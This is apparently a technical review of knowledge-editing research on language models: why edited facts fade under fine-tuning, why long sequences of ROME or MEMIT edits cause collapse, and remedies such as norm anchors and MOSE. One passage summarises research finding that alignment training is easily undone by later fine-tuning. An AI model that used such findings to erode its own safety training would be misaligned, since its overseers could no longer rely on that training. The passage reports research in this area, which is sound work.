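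It is also unclear how much of the shift affects the edited facts. When Cheng and colleagues plotted the two kinds of prompts separately for GPT-J, fine-tuning had clearly separated the models' activations on prompts from the fine-tuning tasks, but the activations of all the models were mixed together on prompts about edited facts. Much of the large shift may therefore be confined to text that resembles the fine-tuning data.

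The paper's comparison of 20 stable edits with 20 erased ones is more directly relevant. In all three models, the stable edits had moved the activations further. This makes sense if a larger change can shrink more before another answer becomes more likely. But the sample is small, and the result is only a correlation, so some other property of the facts might explain both the larger shift and the better survival. The paper is inconsistent about direction. It concludes that the erased edits pointed in a direction closer to that of fine-tuning, but the curves it describes are higher for the stable edits.

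Training only some of the layers is a more direct way to find out where the damage happens. Cheng and colleagues did this with AlphaEdit edits in Llama2, and obtained these efficacy scores on CounterFact:

| Layers trained after editing | 100 edits (%) | 1,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.00 | 100.00 |
| All | 98.00 | 90.55 |
| Only the edited layers | 66.00 | 57.80 |
| Only the other layers | 72.00 | 60.30 |

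The researchers had expected that training only the unedited layers would preserve the edits, but it removed far more of them than training every layer did. Their explanation is that an edit depends on several layers working together, and that training fewer layers changes each one more.

Wen and Zhang found the opposite. They used ROME to edit layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and then trained five layers at a time. The edits fared worst when layer 10 was in the middle of the group, and better when they trained only other layers. The two studies used different models, editors, training data and numbers of edits, and any of these might explain the disagreement.

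In another experiment, Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 and then trained only the layers after a chosen point. When they trained only the layers after layer 40, the edited facts survived as well as pretrained ones. When training began after layer 10, fewer edited facts survived. The edited layer and everything before it were frozen, so neither U nor a change in the key can explain this difference. It must come from how the later layers processed the edited layer's output.

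Models retained pretrained facts about equally well whichever layers were trained. Wen and Zhang suggest that a model learns such facts from many phrasings and stores them across many layers, whereas an edit is stored in one place and often learned from one phrasing. This would explain why pretrained facts last longer than edits, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of location from that of varied phrasing.

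### The directions AlphaEdit uses

Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's edits generally decayed more than MEMIT's, and they suspect this is because AlphaEdit writes in little-used directions. Changes in those directions barely affect the training loss, so fine-tuning can overwrite the edit without raising the loss much.

However, a direction with no effect on the loss also receives no gradient. Suppose AlphaEdit has protected the key (0, 1) and written its edit along (1, 0). If every training text has a key along (0, 1), gradient descent produces an update of the form g(0, 1), which adds nothing to the output for (1, 0) and so leaves the edit intact. The explanation works only if something else changes the layer's response in the unused directions.

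Unrelated training might wear an edit away for several reasons. The fine-tuning data may use directions that were rare in the Wikipedia sample from which AlphaEdit computed its projection. In LoRA, the matrix A is usually initialised randomly, so the product BA will generally change the layer's output even for keys that never occurred in training. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient separately for each weight, which can also move an update outside the directions of the training keys.

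The results fit this account in some settings but not in others. After 1,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J with AlphaEdit, full fine-tuning lowered efficacy only from 99.31% to 98.98%, while LoRA lowered it to 84.74%. We would expect this difference if LoRA's random starting values caused the loss. But LoRA lowered MEMIT's efficacy by the same amount, 14.57 percentage points, although MEMIT's edits aren't confined to unused directions. On GPT2-XL, full fine-tuning reduced AlphaEdit's efficacy from 93.13% to 24.74% but slightly raised MEMIT's.

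Cheng and colleagues suggested the explanation but did not test it. One of the remedies they propose, restricting fine-tuning to updates perpendicular to the edits, would be a good test. If AlphaEdit's edits then lasted much longer, the explanation would be more convincing.

### Rare and common answers

The new answer may also affect whether an edit lasts. Among the examples that Cheng and colleagues examined, edits whose new answer was a common word, such as "English", "Islam" or "piano", tended to last, while those with rarer answers, such as "Lecanorales", tended to disappear. This would happen if fine-tuning moved a model towards words that are probable in general. It might also help explain some of the emergent edits. One model was edited to give "English" as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, but it answered "United States". After fine-tuning, it answered "English".

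This evidence is weak, because Cheng and colleagues picked the examples by hand and did not experimentally vary the frequency of the answers. The lost answers on their list include Poland and Philadelphia, which are not obscure, and the Apple edit disappeared too. The Darrieux edit appears among both the stable and the emergent examples, presumably from different models or settings, so word frequency alone can't have determined the outcome.

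Rare answers could also be more fragile simply because they are longer, since a model usually has to produce a rare name in several tokens. If each token independently has a 90% chance of surviving, a one-token answer survives 90% of the time and a four-token answer 66%. A better test would edit in answers of equal length but different frequency for the same subjects.

### Elasticity

A more general theory is that language models tend to return to what they learned from most of their data. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this elasticity and proposes it to explain why alignment, the training that makes a model safe and helpful, is so easy to undo.

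Their argument treats a model as a compressor: the better it predicts a dataset, the shorter the code it needs to store it. They consider a model fitted to a very large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a much smaller one D₂ (alignment), and a small amount of new data. As the new data grow, the model's fit to both older datasets gets worse, but the changes are inversely proportional to the datasets' sizes:

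|D₁| · Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| · Δ₂

Here Δ is the change in how far the model's predictions are from each dataset. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, new training disturbs the model's fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

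The theorem assumes a model fitted to all three datasets together, each with a particular statistical distribution. ROME instead solves directly for weights that return the new value, however little data supports it. If the formula did apply to an edit, as an extreme case with one sentence set against the whole pretraining corpus, almost any further training would remove the edit, but many edits survive.

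Ji and colleagues also ran experiments in which they trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe dialogues, and then on up to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. Models with more of this initial training started out better but deteriorated faster before the decline slowed. The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. These are real interventions, because Ji and colleagues varied the amount of training themselves. But the later data always directly opposed the earlier data, so the results show little about the effect of unrelated training.

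Another problem is that elasticity doesn't explain why the old answer fails to return, though it could explain why the new one is lost. A model that returns to its pretraining distribution should go back to its old answers. Some edited models did, as with *Savdhaan India*, but Wen and Zhang seldom saw the true answer return.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts elasticity and argues that training examples cause the most return to pretrained behavior when their target answers differ most from the model's own predictions. If this is also true of edits, training on surprising text might damage an edit more than training on predictable text, even when neither text is about the edited fact.

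Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, instead calculate how one small training step changes the probability of a desired behaviour. They split the change into a driving force, which depends on whether the training data look more like the desired answers or the undesired ones, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current predictions. In the simplest case, the rebound force is

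−p₊ Σaᵢ² + p₋ Σbᵢ²

where p₊ is the probability of desired answers and p₋ the probability of all others. The aᵢ are the shares of the possible next tokens among the desired answers, and the bᵢ are their shares among the others. Suppose that 90% of answers are desired, and that the remaining 10% are spread evenly over ten tokens. If the desired answers all use a single token, the force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If they are also spread evenly over ten tokens, it is only −0.08. The narrower the behaviour, the stronger the pull away from it.

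Huang and colleagues' theory suits factual edits better than elasticity does in two respects. A factual edit has a single right answer, which makes it about as narrow as a behaviour can be. The rebound force also doesn't depend on the pretraining data, so a model could lose an edit without going back to its old answer. But in the full formula, the similarity between the training prompts and the test prompts scales both forces. They may be weak for unrelated text, so the question is again how much the keys overlap. Huang and colleagues tested the theory on behaviours such as safety and sentiment, not on edited facts.

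### Is the old fact only masked?

The model may also still encode the old fact after an edit. The edit would then have to keep suppressing that fact, and later training might disturb the suppression. Anyone with a record of the weight change ΔW can already undo the edit by subtracting it from the edited weights, W + ΔW, but in this case the old fact could re-emerge without such a record.

Reversing an edit isn't enough to show this. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, used ROME and MEMIT to write CounterFact edits into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, then used the same method to write the old answers back. The old answer again became more probable than the new one in 98.9% to 99.9% of cases. But writing the old answer back is itself an edit, so it would probably work even if the first edit had erased the fact.

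If the old fact were still in the model after an edit, we might expect restoring it to be easier than replacing it. This was true for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, where paraphrase success was 80.85% for the original edits and 96.23% for the reversals, which restored the old facts. With ROME, however, paraphrase success was slightly lower for the reversals on both models.

Caddeo and colleagues also found higher neighbourhood success after reversal, but this is hard to interpret. CounterFact measures neighbourhood success on similar subjects that share the edited subject's old answer, so a model that gives this answer too readily will score well. After edits made by plain fine-tuning of one layer were reversed, GPT-J scored 99.28%, which looks more like overuse of the old answers than a return to normal.

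*One Mask to Rule Them All* provides stronger evidence, because its method for reversing edits does not need the old answer for each new case. The paper trained a binary mask, which keeps some of the weights in an edited matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training rewarded the mask for making the old answer more probable than the new one, for removing few weights, and for keeping the model's other predictions close to those of the unedited model. For ROME, a single mask was trained on 3,000 separate edits, each with its own edited matrix, and then applied to 1,700 edits not used in training. For MEMIT, each set had 1,000 edits.

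| Editor and model | Weights removed from the layer | Training edits reversed | New edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0% | 90% | 79% |
| ROME, Qwen-2.5 | 15.3% | 87% | 68% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 87% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Qwen-2.5 | 7.9% | 88% | 70% |

The masks reversed over 80% of the training edits in every case, and around 70% or more of the new ones. An edit counted as reversed if the old answer became more probable than the new one. On a stricter test, which required the model's top prediction to match the unedited model's, the masks succeeded on 60% to 78% of the new edits. For kinds of relation absent from their training, they reversed 77% of ROME edits on GPT-2 XL and 59% on LLaMA-3.2. Since a mask contains no information about a new subject, the old answer must come from the rest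 of the model.

The same study also gives evidence of the unusually strong signal that, according to its explanation, hides the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution to the answer's score about 35 times larger, and later attention layers also contributed much more. Applying the mask greatly reduced the attention layers' extra contribution but left the later MLP layers' contributions much the same. When the mask was active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which shows that ROME relies heavily on the masked weights. The experiment is less direct evidence about attention, because it changed an MLP layer's weights and not the attention itself.

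An edit that depends on an unusually strong signal could be easy to wear away. Training could undo the edit without changing the edited matrix, just by weakening the signal or the response of later layers to it. This might also explain why the Apple edit disappeared so quickly despite starting at 99.2%.

But in Wen and Zhang's experiments, losing an edit rarely brought the old fact back, though it should have if the edit only hid that fact. Perhaps the signal, once weakened by fine-tuning, can no longer produce the new answer but still blocks the old one. *One Mask to Rule Them All* did not include any fine-tuning, so this is a guess. One way to check would be to apply the mask to a model after fine-tuning has changed its answer from Apple to Intel, and see whether the answer becomes Microsoft.

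## How a long series of edits damages a model

Later edits can also erase facts from earlier edits while the model otherwise works normally. Enough edits can cause a separate failure, collapse, in which the model can no longer do ordinary language tasks and often can't take in new facts either.

Later edits undo earlier ones because their keys overlap. In the first two-dimensional example, moving the Space Needle to Paris also pushed the second tower's output to (0, 1.4). Suppose someone corrects this error by editing the second tower, with key (0.6, 0.8), to return (1, 0), for Seattle. The gap is (1, −1.4), and the edit also adds 0.6 of it to the Space Needle's output. That output changes from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.16), which puts the Space Needle back in Seattle.

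Most pairs of subjects overlap far less than this, but small shifts add up. If each of 1,000 later edits moves an output by 2% of a typical gap in a random direction, the net movement will be about 63% of a gap.

### Slow loss and sudden collapse

Early work on editing mostly tested a model after one edit or a few. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J over long sequences of edits. It drew four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact edits, with no subject repeated within a sample, and applied each sample one edit at a time. The editors were ROME, MEND and constrained fine-tuning, which trains the layer that ROME edits but limits how far its weights can move. The paper also applied 2,000 edits to GPT-J one at a time with MEMIT.

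As the edits accumulated, the experiments measured whether each new edit worked and how many earlier ones the model retained. About every ten edits, they also tested the model on 200 examples from each of four tasks in GLUE, a standard set of language tests. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of a review, recognise paraphrases, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

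| Editor | New edits | Earlier edits | GLUE tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | Mostly fail | Almost all lost at once | Sudden loss |
| Constrained fine-tuning | Succeed | Rapid loss, with only a handful left at any time | Steady decline |
| ROME | Succeed until the collapse | Slow loss, then nearly all at once | Slow decline, then collapse |
| MEMIT | Usually succeed until the collapse | About a third of ROME's losses | Little decline on GPT-J |

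With ROME, the success rate of new edits was a poor measure of damage to the model. It stayed near 100% while neighbourhood success and GLUE scores fell and earlier edits disappeared. Then a single update, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit depending on the sample, made the model forget almost everything it had been taught and fail every task. MEMIT lasted longer, until about the 1,400th edit.

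The study calls the slow phase gradual forgetting and the sudden one catastrophic forgetting. Both terms cover lost edits as well as lost abilities, and differ only in how fast the damage happens. In the MEMIT runs, the two kinds of loss did not always happen together. GPT-J lost some of its edits while its GLUE scores held up, and GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before its sudden collapse.

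### Disabling edits

A single ROME edit can cause a sudden collapse without accumulated damage from earlier edits. The study took the edits that had triggered a collapse and made each of them first, in an undamaged model, and the model still collapsed. These "disabling edits" moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did, although they succeeded by ROME's own test. With MEMIT, the edit at which the model collapsed was harmless when it came first.

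Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found no reason for such large updates in ROME's mathematics, but they did find one in its code. In two places, the original code replaced the averaged key k with k′, the key for the prompt with nothing before it:

ΔW = (v* − Wk′)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k′)

In the correct formula, the denominator is kᵀC⁻¹k, which is always positive and is tiny only if k is. The code's denominator instead measures the overlap between two different vectors, k and k′, so it can be close to zero. If C is the identity, k = (1, 0) and k′ = (0.01, 1), the code's denominator is 0.01, and the update is 100 times as large as the gap it should close. The layer still returns exactly v* for k′, because multiplying the update by k′ cancels the small denominator. An edit can therefore pass the test on its own prompt and still wreck the model.

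Their corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout. Gupta and his co-authors ran both versions on 5,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-J, and the unusually large updates disappeared. They also disappeared from a version that used k′ throughout, so the fault lay in mixing the two keys. When the researchers applied all 5,000 edits in sequence, GPT-J no longer collapsed:

| GPT-J, 5,000 CounterFact edits | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Neighbourhood (%) |
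|---|---|---|---|
| Original ROME, in sequence | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| r-ROME, in sequence | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |
| r-ROME, each edit in a fresh model | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 |

The slower damage continued after the correction. Neighbourhood success was 21 percentage points lower after a sequence than after separate edits, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that updates still grow and task performance still declines over long sequences. Even so, older results for sequential ROME are hard to interpret because they combine the method's damage with the effects of a bug. These include the ROME results in the table of four editors above and probably Meng and colleagues' test of 10,000 successive ROME edits.

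A more recent paper, Singh's *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), reports a much worse result for ROME. After 25 sequential edits, GPT-2 XL had kept none of the edited facts and none of the unrelated answers it should have preserved. ROME failed the same way on GPT-J, whereas MEMIT scored 100% on both edited facts and unrelated answers at every recorded checkpoint. Singh concludes that the problem is specific to ROME and not general to weight editing.

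Singh ran ROME through EasyEdit, a public editing toolkit, but doesn't specify whether this was the original code or the corrected version, r-ROME, so the result can't count against r-ROME. Something also seems to have been wrong with the GPT-2 XL setup, where even single ROME edits succeeded only 20% of the time and preserved no neighbouring answers. Meng and colleagues' single edits had done far better on the same model.

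The GPT-J result is harder to dismiss, because 98.8% of Singh's single ROME edits worked on that model. But the collapse came at 25 edits, earlier than any ROME collapse in the 2024 study, which used the original code. A rerun with r-ROME would show whether the implementation caused the early collapse. The MEMIT result also doesn't fully support Singh's conclusion, because Singh doesn't report how many edits had been made by the last checkpoint, and in other studies MEMIT collapsed after several hundred edits or more.

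### Why the weights grow

Abnormally large weights often accompany a collapse, even when no single edit caused it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain how ordinary edits can produce such weights. They measure the size of a matrix by its Frobenius norm, ‖W‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

With C as the identity, ROME's update becomes

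ΔW = (v_new − v_old) kᵀ / ‖k‖²

where v_old = Wk is what the layer returns before the edit. Expanding the square gives

‖W + ΔW‖² = ‖W‖² + 2⟨W, ΔW⟩ + ‖ΔW‖²

For an update of this form, the sum of products ⟨W, ΔW⟩ is (v_new − v_old)ᵀWk / ‖k‖². Since Wk is v_old, the last two terms together are

(2(v_new − v_old)ᵀv_old + ‖v_new − v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

Multiplying this out cancels every product of v_new with v_old and leaves

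‖W + ΔW‖² − ‖W‖² = (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

So ‖W‖² grows when the new value is longer than the old one and shrinks when it is shorter, regardless of the new value's direction. In the first two-dimensional example, the output changed from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which has the same length, and ‖W‖² stayed at 2. If ROME had written (0, 2) instead, ‖W‖² would have risen to 5. For other choices of C, the same equation holds with W replaced by WC^(1/2) and k by C^(−1/2)k.

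This equation doesn't say how fast the weights will grow over many edits. For that, Liu and colleagues add an assumption about the lengths of the values. On average, they say,

‖v_new‖² ≈ s_new ‖W‖² + b_new
‖v_old‖² ≈ s_old ‖W‖² + b_old

with s_new greater than s_old. Larger weights then lead to longer new values, which make the weights larger still. If the length of k hardly varies, each edit multiplies ‖W‖² by about

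R = 1 + (s_new − s_old) / ‖k‖²

and adds a constant. Since R is greater than 1, growth is exponential.

To see how much the assumption matters, let ‖W‖² start at 100 and ‖k‖ be 1, with s_new = 0.03, s_old = 0.02 and b_new = b_old. R is then 1.01, and the first edit adds 1 to ‖W‖². The table compares this with a case in which every edit adds exactly 1, however large the weights have become:

| Edits | ‖W‖ if each edit adds 1 to ‖W‖² | ‖W‖ if each edit adds 1% to ‖W‖² |
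|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 14 | 16 |
| 500 | 24 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 33 | 1,448 |

After 100 edits there is little to choose between them, so a short test would give no warning of what happens by 1,000.

ROME's formula does not guarantee that s_new will exceed s_old. A plausible reason that it does is that later layers rescale the hidden state, so the editor has to write a longer correction to have the same effect when the layer's usual output is already long. Liu and colleagues measured these lengths over sequences of edits. The length of k stayed nearly constant, while the squared lengths of the old and new values rose roughly linearly with ‖W‖², more steeply for the new values. When they plotted the logarithm of ‖W‖ against the number of MEMIT edits, they got a nearly straight line for both Llama-3 and GPT-J, as expected if ‖W‖ grows exponentially.

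Editing performance deteriorated as the weights grew. Liu and his co-authors score performance by the harmonic mean of efficacy, paraphrase success and neighbourhood success, and count a model as collapsed at the first checkpoint where this score is 60 or below. With MEMIT making one edit per update, Llama-3 collapsed after 400 edits and GPT-J after 1,600. The GPT-J figure is close to the 1,400 in the 2024 study, which located the collapse differently.

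The growth can't stay exponential forever, and in one set of measurements it slowed well before the last edit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, tracked one of GPT-J's edited matrices through 10,000 MEMIT edits. Its norm grew 53-fold over the first 2,000 edits, from 106 to 5,590, but less than fourfold over the next 8,000. The exponential formula may therefore describe the growth leading up to a model's collapse better than the growth afterwards.

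So far this is only a correlation between large weights and bad performance. Liu and colleagues ran two experiments that go beyond correlation. In one, they took the first 4,000 CounterFact edits and sorted them by the length of the value vector MEMIT would write for each in the unedited Llama-3. After 300 edits, the combined score was 51.5 when they started with the longest, 84.9 when they started with the shortest, and 85.9 in the original order. By 1,000 edits, all three were at about 50. The runs differed in more than order at 300 edits, because each had by then written a different set of facts, and facts that need long values may be harder to write for other reasons.

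In the other experiment, they rescaled every new value to a fixed length, which breaks the feedback directly. The growth slowed and the collapse came later, so the length of the values seems to cause part of the damage. But models edited with MEMIT still collapsed eventually, which suggests that something else is also involved.

Large weights could harm the model by giving later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Liu and colleagues ran 1,000 factual prompts unrelated to the edits through a model after 100 and 500 MEMIT edits. The edited layer's outputs had shifted away from their original average and become much more spread out, especially after 500 edits. The 2024 study had proposed the same explanation for ROME. Pretraining fits the layers to one another, and editing changes only one of them.

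### Damage to the dominant directions

The same amount of change can be harmless in one direction and disastrous in another. Zhang and colleagues study direction using the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts. Each part takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and puts the result along one direction in the output. The input directions are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. Zhang and colleagues call the directions with the largest singular values the dominant directions.

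They claim that a model's general abilities depend mainly on these dominant directions, and that repeated editing corrupts those directions. They test this in stages on the MLP matrices of LLaMA3-8B.

First, they rebuilt the matrices from only the largest singular values, enough to make up 5% of the total. The model kept 62.6% of its original performance on four GLUE tasks. They then divided the singular directions into ten groups, each with a tenth of the total, and added random changes of equal Frobenius norm to one group at a time. Changes to the top two groups sharply reduced performance, while changes to the bottom three had little or no effect.

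Zhang and colleagues find it paradoxical that the most important directions are also the most fragile. This would be less surprising if the layer's usual keys mostly point along the dominant input directions, because a change there would then alter the output for far more ordinary text than the same change elsewhere. ROME uses the key covariance C for the same reason.

In the last stage, they made 2,000 CounterFact edits with MEMIT, in 20 rounds of 100. They compared the dominant parts of the edited and original matrices by cosine similarity, which is 1 for matrices that differ only in scale and 0 for perpendicular ones. They also tracked the individual dominant directions, which gradually turned until they were almost perpendicular to the originals by round 20. By then the model had lost nearly all of its general abilities.

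Editing success and GLUE scores fell quickly after round 10, but the similarity of the dominant parts dropped sharply only after about round 15. The slow turning of individual directions might account for the earlier losses, but this experiment can't rule out that some other damage came first.

### The condition number

Another measure is the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one. It is higher the more unevenly a matrix stretches its inputs. A matrix that stretches every direction equally has a condition number of 1. If a matrix stretches one direction 1,000 times as much as another, a small error in the first can end up larger than the signal in the second.

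*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) tracked the condition number while three editing methods made sequences of CounterFact edits to LLaMA-2 7B. When the condition number rose steeply, the model's general abilities often fell rapidly. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that ROME and MEMIT substantially increased both the condition number and the Frobenius norm in LLaMA3-8B.

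However, a stable norm and condition number don't guarantee a healthy model. Xu and colleagues prove that both stay unchanged when W is multiplied on the left by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the layer's outputs without changing their lengths, and they confirm this by applying a series of random orthogonal matrices. But a random rotation would send the layer's output in directions that later layers can't use, and would almost certainly ruin the model. (Their own editing method avoids this by choosing a rotation that keeps the old outputs close to where they were.) The comparison of dominant directions is more informative here because it would detect the rotation.

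### One process or three?

These accounts mostly describe the same process. The squared Frobenius norm of a weight matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, so the norm can't grow unless at least one singular value does. For example, if an edit changes the 2×2 identity matrix so that the key (1, 0) returns (100, 0), the squared norm rises from 2 to 10,001, the condition number rises from 1 to 100, and the direction the edit wrote dominates the matrix.

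Something similar seems to happen in real models. After Zhang and colleagues made 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the Frobenius norm was 199 times its original value, but the sum of the absolute values of the entries was only 5.7 times as large. The two ratios would be equal if every weight had grown by the same factor, so the growth must be concentrated in a small share of the weights. We would expect this if a few very large singular values had come to dominate the matrix.

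The interventions don't show which account is right either. Zhang and colleagues also removed the part of every update that affected the original dominant directions. The model kept its abilities much longer, but the norm also ended at 163 instead of 20,947. Damage to the dominant directions may drive the norm's growth, or the filter may make each update smaller, which would weaken the feedback between values and weights. Rescaling the values has the same ambiguity, because shorter values also disturb the dominant directions less.

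The random changes of equal size come closest to isolating the effect of direction, because only direction varies between them. They show that direction matters apart from size. But they were single random changes to an undamaged model, so they can't show how much of an actual collapse is due to direction and how much to size. An experiment could test this by letting the norm grow as it does under MEMIT, but only in directions outside the dominant ones. If the model still worked normally, growth alone would not explain the collapse.

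Of the three, the condition number has the weakest case for being a cause of collapse. The evidence is a correlation, and the growth of the largest singular values already explains why the condition number would rise.

### A thousand edits at once, or one after another

The feedback between values and weights requires a sequence of updates, so it can't occur within a single batch. When Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one update, efficacy was 98.9%. When Zhang and colleagues used it to write 10,000 facts into the same model in 100 rounds of 100, efficacy was only 54.0%, little better than chance. When MEMIT writes one fact at a time, GPT-J collapses after about 1,500 facts. The studies used different code and settings, so the exact gaps may not be reliable, but they are very large.

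Part of the reason is that a batch editor solves for all the new facts together. In the example at the start of this section, writing Seattle for the second tower undid the Space Needle's move to Paris. A joint solution can satisfy both requests. The matrix with rows (0, 1.25) and (1, −0.75) returns (0, 1) for the Space Needle's key and (1, 0) for the second tower's, as intended. But it also changes the results for other keys, such as (0, 1), which originally returned itself and now returns (1.25, −0.75).

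When MEMIT makes updates in sequence, it doesn't protect earlier edits. C₀ is computed from sample text, so it doesn't account for facts from previous updates unless they happen to resemble that text. If MEMIT added K₁K₁ᵀ to C₀ after every update, and the keys and target values never changed, a single layer would end up with the same weights whether the facts arrived together or one by one. AlphaEdit includes a term for the keys of earlier edits for a similar purpose.

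But the keys and target values do change. In a batch, the editor computes every target value in the unedited model, whereas in a sequence it computes each one in a model that earlier edits have already altered, so longer values and larger weights can reinforce each other. Each update is also designed to preserve whatever the layer returns at that moment, including errors from previous updates, and nothing in the procedure moves the layer's outputs back towards the original ones.

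The damage also depends on how many facts each update writes. On Llama-3, MEMIT collapsed within 400 updates when each wrote one fact, but when each wrote 100, performance began to fall quickly after only about ten updates. Each larger update evidently did more damage, even if it did less per fact.

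## Whether the damage from repeated editing can be prevented

Several newer editing methods try to prevent collapse as edits accumulate. Depending on the method, they hold constant the length of the written values, the singular values of the matrix, the layer's responses to earlier keys, or the whole main network.

### Fixing the length of each value

The rescaling with which Liu and colleagues broke the feedback between values and weights is also their proposed remedy, known as norm anchors. They first make trial edits to randomly chosen facts in the unedited model and record the typical length, τ, of the new value vectors. After that, the editor computes each new value v as usual, but writes

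τ v / ‖v‖

into the matrix instead, a vector that points in the same direction as v and always has length τ.

If C is the identity, each edit then changes ‖W‖² by (τ² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖². As W grows, the old outputs v_old get longer, and W stops growing once their length reaches τ. In the earlier numerical example, ‖W‖ rose from 10 to 1,448 over 1,000 edits. If both constants b in that example are zero, the first new value has a squared length of 3. If every later value has the same length, ‖W‖² approaches 3/0.02 = 150, so ‖W‖ stays below 12.3.

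MEMIT with norm anchors still collapsed eventually, but Liu and colleagues report that anchored editing showed no clear degradation over two entire datasets, with 19,086 zsRE edits and 20,877 CounterFact edits made one at a time. This was not true of any other editor in their comparison. In their long-run results for Llama-3 on CounterFact, efficacy was 98.0% with anchors, 66.3% for AlphaEdit and 60.1% for another editor, UltraEdit. However, neighbourhood success with anchors fell from 89.8% before editing to 60.4%, which means many edits still affected similar subjects. On zsRE with Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit had slightly higher efficacy than anchored editing (97.3% against 96.8%).

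### Rotating the outputs

Xu and colleagues keep the norm and condition number exactly constant. Their method, MOSE (Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing), replaces W with RW, where R is an orthogonal matrix. Since a random R would ruin the model, MOSE looks for the one that minimises

λ‖RWK₀ − WK₀‖² + ‖RWK₁ − V₁‖²

The first part measures how much the outputs for old keys K₀ change, and the second measures how far the outputs for new keys K₁ are from the target values V₁. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

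This problem has an exact solution. Let the columns of A be the layer's present outputs for both sets of keys, and the columns of B the outputs it should give. In both matrices, the columns for old keys are multiplied by √λ. The singular value decomposition of BAᵀ is XΣYᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values, and the best orthogonal matrix is R = XYᵀ.

An orthogonal matrix can't change the length of any output or the angle between two outputs, which limits the edits MOSE can make. Suppose W is the identity and MOSE should move the Space Needle's output from (1, 0) to (0, 1) but leave another key's output at (0, 1). No orthogonal matrix can do both, because the two outputs start at right angles and would have to become identical. With λ = 1, one best compromise rotates everything by 45 degrees, so the Space Needle's output becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the other key's becomes (−0.71, 0.71). A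 real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to change one output without disturbing others, but MOSE still doesn't guarantee that other outputs will stay unchanged.

After 4,000 single CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B, MOSE's efficacy was 98.9% and AlphaEdit's was 90.2%. With 500 updates of ten facts each, the figures were 94.2% and 82.2%. Rotation may not account for all of this advantage, because MOSE also chooses a layer for each edit, partly by how strongly the layer responds to the fact, and edits the two layers next to it. Xu and colleagues found that MOSE did worst when it always edited the same predefined layer, better when it chose the layer, and best when it also edited the neighbours.

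### Remembering earlier edits

AlphaEdit's formula has an extra term that protects facts from earlier rounds. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, call editors with such a term history-regularised, and editors without one, such as MEMIT, history-agnostic. They prove upper limits on how much the norm of an edited matrix can grow over t edits:

| Type of editor | Limit on the growth of ‖W‖ |
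|---|---|
| History-agnostic | Proportional to t |
| History-regularised | Proportional to 1 + log t |
| Batch-equivalent (the paper's own method) | Constant, however large t is |
| Post-hoc (trims another editor's updates) | Same as for the other editor |

The proofs assume that keys and corrections have a maximum length. Without a history term, every update can be as large as the first, so the total change after t edits can grow in proportion to t. A history-regularised editor, in effect, divides each update by a matrix that contains all the earlier keys. This matrix grows with every edit, so the limit on update number t is about 1/t of the limit on the first. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t is at most 1 + log t. Going from 100 edits to 10,000 therefore multiplies the limit on the total change by 100 without a history term, and by about 1.8 with one.

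The batch-equivalent method also has a history term, but it computes all keys and target values in a saved copy of the original model, so earlier edits can't lengthen later values. After each edit, the matrix is the same, apart from rounding errors, as if all the edits so far had been made in one batch. This holds exactly only when the method edits a single layer, or several layers independently.

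Post-hoc methods change an update after another editing method has computed it, for instance by setting its smallest entries to zero. When the researchers added four such methods to a version of AlphaEdit without its history term, they helped for only a few hundred edits. But the theoretical limits are worst cases, and a good filter can do much better, like the one Zhang and colleagues applied to MEMIT's updates.

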